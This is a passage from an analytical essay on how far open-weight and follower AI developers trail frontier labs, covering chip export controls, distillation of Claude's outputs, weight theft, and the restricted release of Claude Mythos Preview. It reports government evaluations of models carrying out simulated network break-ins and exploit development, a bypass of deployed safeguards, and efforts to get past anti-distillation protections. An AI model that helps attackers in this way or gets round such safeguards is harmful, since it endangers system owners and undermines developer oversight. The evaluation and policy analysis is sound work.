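The gap in points also suggests that four months is a low estimate. It averaged 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11). Epoch AI compares this to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from one to the other.

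The later average is hard to compare with the October 2025 average of three months and 7 points, so the difference does not necessarily mean that the gap has widened. The earlier average covers almost three years and the later one only five months. The point scale has also changed. Epoch AI described the earlier 7-point gap as similar to that between o3 and GPT-5, but its later table puts those two models less than 3 points apart.

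The measured lag also depends on which followers and skills are compared. Chinese models, whether open-weight or not, trailed American ones by seven months on average after 2023, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a spatial reasoning test that uses photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture. The same page puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier, but that estimate covers only cyber capabilities.

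### One model, several lags

The measures differ widely on Llama 3.1 405B. By Raschka's method, when Meta released it in July 2024, it was as good as OpenAI's GPT-4o, released 71 days earlier, in May. Cloutier and colleagues rated it well below GPT-4o, with a combined score of 86 against 95.5. On their tests, the first open-weight model to match GPT-4o was DeepSeek V3, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

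A third measure comes from WeirdML, which tests how well models solve unusual machine-learning problems by writing code. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that it took more than a year for an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, to match GPT-4 on this test. Raschka's chart begins in May 2024, the month of GPT-4o's release. If it omits earlier closed models that scored as high as Llama, his figure of 71 days is too low.

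DeepSeek-R1 had a similar history. Raschka's lag of 130 days counts R1 as matching OpenAI's o1 preview on the day R1 came out. On Cloutier and colleagues' tests, the first R1 still scored 12 points below the o1 preview, and an updated version closed the gap only in May 2025, so they put the lag at 8.5 months. They also say that hardly anyone used R1 for economically valuable work, despite its scores.

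Gaps in score vary even more than gaps in time, because a single open-weight or closed release can change them immediately. The next table shows the gap between a leading open-weight model and the best closed models on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index at four times in 2026.

| Month | Open-weight model | Closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.5 | 6 points |
| June | GLM-5.2 | Claude Fable 5 | 9 points |
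| July | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | 3 points |
| December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | The top closed models | 11 to 12 points |

Open-weight models appeared to be catching up with the frontier between April and July, but falling behind between July and December. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 and ranked fourth among 215 models. By 4 December, EconoTimes reported that it was 11 to 12 points behind the top model, although by Raschka's measure the frontier had reached Kimi's level only three months earlier.

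Part of the movement comes from changes in the tests. Kimi K2.6 scored 54 on the index in April. GLM-5.2 did much better than Kimi K2.6 on Cloutier and colleagues' benchmarks but scored only 51 on the index in June, probably because Artificial Analysis had moved to harder tests in between. Gaps from different months are therefore comparable only if they use the same version of the index.

A single index also combines strengths and weaknesses that matter to different users. Kimi K3 answered 46% of the questions correctly in Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, up from 33% for Kimi K2.6. But its hallucination rate, a measure of how readily it gives a false answer, also rose from 39% to 51%. K3's overall result on the test improved, but a user who needs to trust the answers might not prefer it to K2.6.

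### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these lags start from the day the leader released its model, but the leader always has the model before then. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4 218 days after finishing its training. In a more recent case that Cloutier and colleagues consider, if Anthropic finished training Mythos, the model behind Fable 5, in mid-February 2026, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable 5 in June.

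On that assumption, Anthropic had the capability 289 days (more than nine months) before Ergo matched it in December, rather than 175 days. Ergo must also have existed for some time before its release, so the real gap between the two companies was probably shorter than 289 days. Release dates misstate the gap only when the two companies' delays before release differ. If a leader tests its models for months before release and its followers release theirs as soon as training ends, the leader looks less far ahead than it is.

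Epoch AI notes that leading laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, cost or competition, and a model without enough public test results gets no score on its index. If the leaders keep more of their best models private, published estimates of the lag will shrink even if the followers are no closer.

Followers can also make their lag look shorter by turning public benchmark problems into reinforcement learning tasks. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, and thinks this training is a plausible reason. Developers of closed models can do this too, but apparently do it less.

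Both errors make followers look closer to the frontier than they are, so an estimate that the best open-weight models lag by four to six months is more likely to be too short than too long.

### Why the lag persists

The leaders also overtake each other more often than they used to. GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for about a year. According to Epoch AI, the second-longest stay was o1's, at little more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

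Models may be spending less time in the lead because developers release new ones much more often, rather than because rivals imitate them faster. A developer can end its own model's lead by releasing a better one. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days on average in the most recent period they studied, compared with every 213 days in the first. The recent rate would produce a new leader about every seven weeks, whether or not developers were copying one another.

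For developers further back, the lag behind the frontier has stayed within a fairly narrow range since 2023, while leaders and followers have both improved greatly. Epoch AI tentatively attributes this to the ratio between their compute, which has not changed much either. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

The size of the lag is harder to explain than its persistence. Under the simple model of falling costs, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would be only seven months behind if the cost of a given capability fell about 22-fold a year, faster than most estimates. At least one of three explanations, and possibly all of them, must be true: methods have improved faster than those estimates suggest, followers have had help, for instance by learning from the leaders' outputs, or followers' benchmark scores exaggerate what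 their models can do.

The published lags also describe the fastest follower rather than a typical one. Epoch AI and Raschka look for the best open-weight model on a given date, and dozens of developers compete to produce it. When DeepSeek slowed down, Moonshot and Z.ai took its place. The four-month average is therefore an estimate of how soon at least one developer will match a new model. A particular company or government will probably take longer, as Meta, Amazon and Mistral did.

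For a developer thinking of withholding a model, the fastest follower matters most, especially if that follower publishes its weights. Moonshot's success made a capability available to every actor with enough chips to run Kimi K3.1 Pro, including those that could never have trained it. But this access depends on developers choosing to publish their weights, and they can change course. Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but the company later kept Muse Spark closed. The Chinese company Baidu moved toward open models after R1. If the best followers stop publishing their weights, open-weight models will fall further behind the frontier even if the followers themselves do not.

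On 3 December 2026, the best closed model on Raschka's index, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 and the best open-weight model scored 337. By then, anyone could download a model as capable as the best one available at the start of September. If the lag holds, an open-weight model will match Fable 5.2 within several months, but the leading developers will probably have released something better by that time. EleutherAI was right that followers would reach each level, but they have done so only after the leaders had surpassed it, so at any given moment a few developers have had abilities that nobody else could match.

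## Can a well-funded follower be slowed by denying it chips and model outputs?

EleutherAI's premise that money buys the rest assumes that someone will sell it. In late 2026, the Chinese developers closest to the frontier wanted more computing power than the US government would let them have. American developers were also trying to stop these companies from training on the outputs of American models. Both restrictions tightened that autumn, so the evidence about their effects is recent and comes mostly from press reports.

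### Why compute is easier to deny than knowledge

Chips are easier to withhold than published methods, which can be copied at almost no cost and can't be taken back by their authors. A chip can be in only one place at a time, and few companies can make one good enough for a frontier training run. Nvidia designs most of these chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's, and TSMC relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A government with legal power over any of these companies can block a sale no matter what the buyer offers.

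Large clusters are also hard to hide. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, and their owner has to arrange a building, a power supply and a network. Training methods are easier to move, because a researcher who changes jobs can take one along without any equipment.

### The American controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the controls as growing stricter over time, though not steadily.

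The United States loosened its chip export controls in January 2026. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that officials began to judge licence applications for Nvidia's H200 chip case by case instead of presuming refusal, and that the government imposed a 25% tariff. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) also limits shipments of such a chip to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. A well-funded buyer can pay the tariff, but the volume limit applies however much it is willing to pay.

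Chinese companies could also rent time on someone else's chips. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, confirmed that Chinese companies needed a licence for advanced chips even at their sites outside China. But the bureau had earlier advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, since the customer receives no hardware or software, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres in Southeast Asia rented more and more capacity to Chinese customers.

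The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, restricts this trade. Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give significant computing power to companies based in Macau, China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre that later starts serving such companies also needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving them have until 17 February 2027 to get one if they want to continue. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops.

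It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau thinks chips are likely to be diverted, with an exception for American companies. It narrows the ways foundries and chip packagers can show that a customer's design isn't a restricted AI chip. This is meant to stop Chinese designers from having such chips made abroad.

The threshold for "significant" computing power is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a total of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The table shows how long some earlier training runs would take on 750 H100s working at a third of full speed.

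| Training run | Operations | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.15 × 10²³ | 15 days |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 9 months |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 years |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 64 years |

Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve these times. Even so, a Chinese company that rents less than the threshold can train a GPT-3 in two weeks but cannot train a frontier model soon enough to be useful. The rule is therefore consistent with EleutherAI's point about GPT-3 and targets only much larger training runs.

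The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought existing law didn't grant that power. Morrison Foerster also says some of the rule's claims about past data-centre deals are contestable.

### First effects

The clearest report of a delay concerns Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Reuters story in The Business Times). It had not done so by late that month, and one of those people expected the new rule to push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

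Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* attributes the delay to reduced access to chips, but Reuters' source blamed the delay up to that point partly on better safeguards against distillation, meaning training on another model's outputs. A rule that took effect on 19 November can hardly explain why a model due that month was unfinished.

Moonshot has more to lose from the rule because it rents its computing and prefers providers abroad. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that losing all of its overseas computing could stretch the usual six months between major releases to a year or more, and that capacity in China couldn't make up for the loss. The person expected Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027. Moonshot had also reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia and was looking for computing to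 rent in Europe.

A longer interval between releases raises the average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as before. By the earlier formula, a developer that is 64 days behind at each release is 154 days behind on average if it releases a model every 180 days, and about 247 days behind if it releases one every 365 days. Smaller updates such as Kimi K3.1 Pro would reduce the difference, and another follower could take Moonshot's place.

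The rental market reacted quickly but only slightly. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 a few weeks later. These figures come from the start-up Liquid Compute, whose chief executive, Ronit Jain, says providers in Asia were trying to sell unused capacity to American buyers. He also says prices had started falling in October, before the government announced the rule, so the rule can't explain the whole decline. The price was still 58% higher than a year earlier. If Jain is right about the buyers, some of the computing that the rule denies to Chinese developers goes to American developers instead.

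Other reports suggest larger disruption to come. *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*, from Tom's Hardware, relays a Financial Times report that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four countries in the region. A Singapore company with a contract to supply ByteDance was losing $500 million in financing because banks had stopped extending credit.

### How much delay a shortage can cause

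The simple model of falling costs gives a rough idea of what such losses could mean. It describes a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, when both budgets grow 2.4-fold a year and the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. If the follower's compute drops by a factor of k and then resumes its growth, the lag increases by

log k / log(2.4 × 6) years

If the follower's compute stops growing, it can catch up only through better methods, which cut the compute needed for a given capability 6-fold a year. The follower therefore reaches a capability (log G)/(log 6) years after the leader, where G is the leader's compute divided by the follower's when the leader reaches it. G starts at 10 and grows 2.4-fold a year.

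| Follower's compute | Lag |
|---|---|
| Grows as before | 10 months |
| Falls by a quarter, then resumes growth | 12 months |
| Falls by half, then resumes growth | 13 months |
| Stops growing: capabilities the leader reaches now | 15 months |
| Stops growing: capabilities the leader reaches in two years | 27 months |

The lags in the table are longer than most observed lags, so the differences between rows are more informative than the lags. A one-time loss delays the follower by a few months at most, unless it loses far more than half, whereas a permanent limit sets it back further every year.

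For China as a whole, the loss of rented computing would be closest to the second row. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. The average hides large differences between companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while others train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.)

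### Stockpiles, smuggling and Chinese chips

Whether the limit lasts depends on the chips China already has and those it can make. ChinaTalk's *China’s Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* estimates that the country added at least a million AI chips in 2024, about 70% of them from Nvidia and 30% from Huawei. That is enough in theory for several clusters of 100,000, but companies and local governments without the necessary skills had bought many of the chips and scattered them among poor data centres, so some stood idle while developers complained of shortages. A follower needs many chips in one well-run cluster, which a large national total does not guarantee.

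Smuggling adds to China's supply of chips. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported in mid-2025 that banned chips worth $1 billion had entered China since April. Assuming $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be 25,000 chips, enough for a serious training run if one company had them all. US officials have been investigating a Singapore company, Megaspeed, over allegations that it smuggled Nvidia chips into China.

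Huawei's chips are the only one of these sources whose supply could grow for years without American consent, but so far they have been hard to use for training. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that DeepSeek postponed a model after failing to train it on them. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, against 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200 when it runs a model. By that measure, Huawei would need 25 chips to match one of Nvidia's, so engineers would have to make many more chips work together. DeepSeek and Z.ai are nonetheless working with Huawei on training systems. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for showing whether they can sustain long training runs.

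Better methods can also compensate for missing chips. By Z.ai's own account, the design of its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 lets it match models three or four times as large. The Hindustan Times opinion article *China’s Z.ai and America’s Self-Defeating AI Strategy* made a similar case in 2025. Washington had blacklisted Zhipu (now Z.ai) that January, and about six months later the company released GLM-4.5, a competitive model that could run on eight of Nvidia's less powerful H20 chips. The article concluded that the controls had failed and were pushing China to build its own industry.

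The chips needed to run a model are little guide to the chips needed to train it, however, and in 2025 Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips abroad. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says his research shows that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the US does not allow Nvidia to export to China. If he is right, the controls did not keep these companies from using the chips, and their success is little evidence of what they could have done without them.

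The article's warning about Chinese industry is more plausible. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, but that the move to Chinese chips could later leave developers less exposed to foreign restrictions. The controls may therefore slow Chinese developers at first but have less influence on them later.

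Chip controls may also encourage the spread of models. Mint reports that the shortage hurt Chinese companies most when they ran their models for customers. Moonshot, for example, publicly acknowledged complaints that Kimi K2 was very slow. One response was to publish the weights so that companies elsewhere could run the model on their own chips. If this is partly why Chinese developers release their weights, the controls have helped make available to everyone a capability they were meant to deny China.

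### What a student model can learn from its teacher

Distillation, in which a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model, also reduces the need for chips. Companies routinely distill their own models to get smaller, cheaper ones. The teacher's owner can train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, while an outsider usually sees only the text and trains the student to imitate it.

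The text is still valuable because it contains solutions that the student would rarely find on its own. If a student solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts, then with reinforcement learning alone it needs about 1,000 attempts for each success it can learn from. A teacher that can solve the problem supplies a success straight away, and if it also writes out its reasoning, the student can imitate the steps as well as the answer. The follower needs less computing and spends less on experts to write examples.

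The student model doesn't receive the teacher's weights, its training data or the method that produced it. Without good pretraining of its own, the student will pick up the teacher's style but not its ability. It also copies some of the teacher's mistakes, and it learns only from answers to the questions someone asked. A student can outperform its teacher on some tasks if its developer adds further reinforcement learning, but not through imitation alone. A developer can distil only an existing model that it can use.

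### The allegations and the replies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude on a large scale. The News International's *Alibaba's 28.8m exchanges reveal China's AI extraction strategy* reports 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek and 16.4 million for Moonshot and MiniMax together. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges since April. Anthropic's report of 10 September gave much higher numbers, summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

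| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | June and July | over 3.4 million |

Anthropic also accused Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. It said Alibaba had collected Claude's reasoning and used it to fine-tune three versions of its Qwen models. According to Anthropic, Alibaba also used Claude to help with research on model architecture and reinforcement learning. Such research help is another way, besides distillation, that a follower can benefit from access to a leader's model.

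OpenAI has given no comparable figures. It said it had disrupted an effort to extract hidden reasoning from its models and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. It told China's National Business Daily in July that the gains came from original changes to the architecture. Even if that is true, Moonshot could still have trained on Claude's outputs. Neither Moonshot nor Z.ai immediately answered Reuters' questions in November.

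Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check its records, but other sources partly support its claims. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that two days before Anthropic's report, the FBI and two other US agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024. According to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models learn from the answers of ChatGPT and other American models. These sources give good reason to believe that the practice is common, but none of them measures how much it helps.

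### How much of the catching up is distillation?

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much distillation contributes to a follower's performance. Training the same model with and without the teacher's outputs would measure this. The accused companies could run that experiment, but they have no reason to publish the results.

Exchange counts give only a sense of scale. According to Reuters, the exchanges that Anthropic reported in September total nearly 200 million. If they averaged 1,000 tokens each, that would be 0.2 trillion tokens, which is less than GPT-3's training text and a small fraction of the trillions that developers now use for pretraining, but a very large amount for post-training. This fits Chan's view that measures against distillation mainly affect post-training and the smaller updates between flagship models, while limits on computing power affect the large pretraining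 runs.

Anthropic attributed over six times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Moonshot, yet Moonshot had the strongest Chinese model. This comparison is crude, because some exchanges are worth far more than others and Anthropic counts only those it detected, but it suggests that distillation can't replace a developer's own skill. The timing of the exchanges also suggests this for K3, which Moonshot released in July. Exchanges between May and July came too late to help much with K3's pretraining, though they and the earlier ones could have helped with its post-training.

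The best evidence that distillation matters is that followers seem to slow down when they lose access to model outputs. One source partly blamed safeguards for Z.ai's delay, and another told Reuters that they had slowed Moonshot. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and that developers increasingly hide a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, from customers. Safeguards can also leave a follower further behind by limiting it to older models. According to Infobae, Z.ai first targeted Claude Fable's cybersecurity abilities, found its protections too hard to get past and turned to the older Opus 4.6.

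These defences are limited because a paying customer must receive useful answers, and a student model can learn from any answer the customer sees. One developer's defences also achieve little if another developer's model is nearly as good and easier to distil from. Reuters' source said that Moonshot had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, two months after Anthropic's report. That model had the shortest lag that Raschka recorded among the models above. Either Moonshot had already collected what it needed, or it depends on Claude less than Anthropic's figures suggest.

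This uncertainty makes all the short lags since 2025 harder to interpret. EleutherAI's argument is about replication, but if a follower learned from the leader's outputs, it would have taken longer to catch up alone. A lag of two to four months is therefore weak evidence that a rich follower could match a model it had never been able to use. DeepMind's rapid overtaking of GPT-3 is better evidence for independent replication, since DeepMind already had its own chips, engineers and data.

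We should learn more from the 2027 releases, although the chip rule and the new defences arrived within weeks of each other, so their effects may be hard to separate. If Chan is right, better defences should slow small updates first, and a chip shortage should delay flagships later. Z.ai's case does not fit this well, because GLM-5.5 is a flagship and the source partly blamed the defences for its delay. But flagships also need post-training, so one late model is not enough to tell the two causes apart.

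### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets its capabilities without needing a scaling law, a training run or a research team. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary drive. The thief can also fine-tune the model and train other models on its outputs, without the limits placed on customer accounts. But the weights don't reveal how the developer trained the model, so they are only of limited help in building the next one.

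Chip controls limit how many copies of a stolen model a thief can run at once, but they don't prevent the theft. A US rule of January 2025 created an export classification for the weights of some AI models, but the government never enforced the rule, and it removed the classification in November 2026. A developer that wants to keep its weights from a foreign state therefore has to rely mainly on its own security.

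## What does withholding a model still achieve?

EleutherAI's prediction that well-funded actors would replicate frontier models has mostly come true, though replication has taken months or years. Its conclusion that the technology can't be kept from bad actors is harder to defend, because few of the people who would misuse a frontier model could ever train one. Anthropic provided a good test in 2026 when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview because the model was skilled at breaking into computer systems.

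### From well-funded actors to bad actors

Withholding a model delays some actors longer than others because their means differ. Within one paragraph, EleutherAI moved from "well funded actors" to "just about anyone" and then to "bad actors", as if they all had the same means.

| Who | How they get a capability the leader withholds | How long they wait |
|---|---|---|
| A leading rival, such as OpenAI | Trains its own model | Weeks to months |
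| A well-funded follower, such as Moonshot | Trains its own model, perhaps with help from the leaders' outputs | About two to six months |
| A firm with $10 million for training | Trains its own model once costs have fallen | One to four years, for a capability that costs $1 billion today |
| A criminal group that can't train a model | Downloads a follower's weights, or gets past the safeguards on a public model | Until somebody publishes the weights or a way past the safeguards |

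How long the criminal group waits for a model depends mainly on whether a developer that catches up publishes its weights, which can't be derived from the scaling laws. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek published theirs, but all three could have sold access instead.

Once a model's weights are public, an attacker needs very little money. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated break-in to a company network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the price of one long attempt at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

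EleutherAI's conclusion therefore follows only if at least one well-funded follower publishes what it builds, a premise its post left out. Followers have done so repeatedly since 2022, but only because a few companies found it good for business.

### What each kind of withholding costs a follower

Withholding the weights costs a follower the most, because the follower must then pay for its own training run and the research before it. By the earlier estimate, this costs roughly $2 billion to $4 billion for a frontier model in 2026.

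Withholding the training method delays replication less, and mostly affects inexperienced teams. *Publication decisions for large language models* estimates that if OpenAI had published GPT-3's training code, EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B two months sooner (90% range: one to six months). Meta would have finished OPT-175B only two weeks sooner (one to six weeks), about 2% of the 23 months it took to match GPT-3, because it had more engineers, with more experience. The lack of a large dataset, and of code to prepare one, delayed EleutherAI by about four weeks. These estimates are for a model whose design was public, so withholding the post-training methods of a 2026 model may cause a much longer delay.

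AI coding agents may make it easier to reproduce a method. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that these agents could help people modify or build harmful biological AI tools despite the safeguards on existing ones. In October 2026, AISI published a test of whether agents can rebuild biological tools from limited published information. If they can, a developer that publishes a detailed paper gains little by withholding the weights.

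Withholding public access prevents followers from testing the model and training on its outputs, though nobody has measured how much this slows them.

Withholding news of what a model can do can delay even the richest followers, since DeepMind and Google saw the value of a model like GPT-3 only after OpenAI published its results. But defenders can't prepare for a danger they haven't heard of. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview's weights, its method and public access to it, but announced what the model could do.

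### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, and committed $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same capability soon, and wanted defenders to find and fix flaws in their software first.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. The second test, called The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

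The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone gave it network access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Anthropic's apparent lead over OpenAI lasted only weeks. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also came out in April, solved 71.4% of the expert tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, though AISI's two figures for Mythos Preview differ by more than this 2.8-point gap. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the network attack. AISI thought such skills were increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, a leading rival can acquire them without copying Anthropic's method or even aiming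 for cyber skills.

But the two models were less alike than these scores suggest. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that some evaluators tested an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Glasswing partners received. A newer version later completed both of AISI's simulated networks. Several of the tests were also too easy to separate the best models. When Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including some harder ones, the April version of Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend (90% range 3 to 13) and GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead (1 to 5).

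The advance was mainly in exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. The evidence for an advance in finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but Glasswing also paid for a lot of extra searching. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

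An attacker has to both find and exploit a flaw, while a defender can often repair it without building an attack. Defenders could therefore do much of their work with models already on sale, although a working exploit helps to prove that a flaw is real. By restricting the model, Anthropic was mostly withholding the ability to exploit flaws, which attackers need more than defenders do.

The restricted period was short. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. It said that Anthropic did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version with safeguards, alongside Mythos 5, a less restricted model.

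Three days after that, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a bypass method. The suspension was temporary, since Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September. Anthropic could suspend access only because it had kept the weights, since no one can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

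### How far behind are open-weight models on cyber skills?

AISI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by matching each with closed models that had performed about as well. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on 70 short tasks and Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on the simulated networks. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, so GLM-5.2's lag in cyber capabilities is about the same as its general lag.

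*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a stronger open-weight model, which Moonshot released in July. The table combines Kimi K3's results on The Last Ones with those from AISI's earlier tests. Every model had a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Model | Weights | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 16 | None in 10 |
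| Claude Mythos Preview (April, early version) | Closed | 22 | 3 in 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Open | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Open | 17 | 1 in 10 |
| Most capable US models tested by July | Closed | 28.5 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

Kimi K3 completed about as many steps on average as Opus 4.6, which was five months older. But it completed the whole attack once, little more than three months after AISI reported that Mythos Preview had been the first model to do so. An attacker who can make ten attempts may care more about that one success than about the average.

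The gap was wider in exploit development. The institutes used ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The test gives credit for intermediate steps, and Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 never reached the final step, running code of its own choice on the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws. Partial progress can come before a sudden rise in complete successes, so the next Kimi model won't necessarily fail too.

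Private testers saw a smaller gap. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on par with leading US models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities. This is compatible with the institutes' findings, because open-weight models may be close to the frontier at finding vulnerabilities but well behind at exploiting them.

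We also can't infer from a lag of four to seven months when an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview. AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones from before the April jump, and warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump. If they follow the actual frontier at the same distance, they should match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. But if closed models generally need another seven months to reach its level, as Epoch AI's trend implies, and open-weight models then need four to seven more, they would match it between March and June 2027. The July tests came too early to show which is right.

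The institutes also tested the American models with their safeguards switched off. A criminal can't normally use them in that form, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A less capable open-weight model could therefore be more useful to an attacker than a better model that refuses to help.

### The case for delay

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when people can clearly see that a dangerous capability is coming and when it is widely available. Society can use this time to prepare, for example by improving the security of power companies or stockpiling protective equipment against a pandemic.

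Toner accepts much of EleutherAI's reasoning about cost. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. The frontier gets more expensive to reach every year, so a government can watch the few companies that can reach it. But more and more people can build a fixed capability as its cost falls each year.

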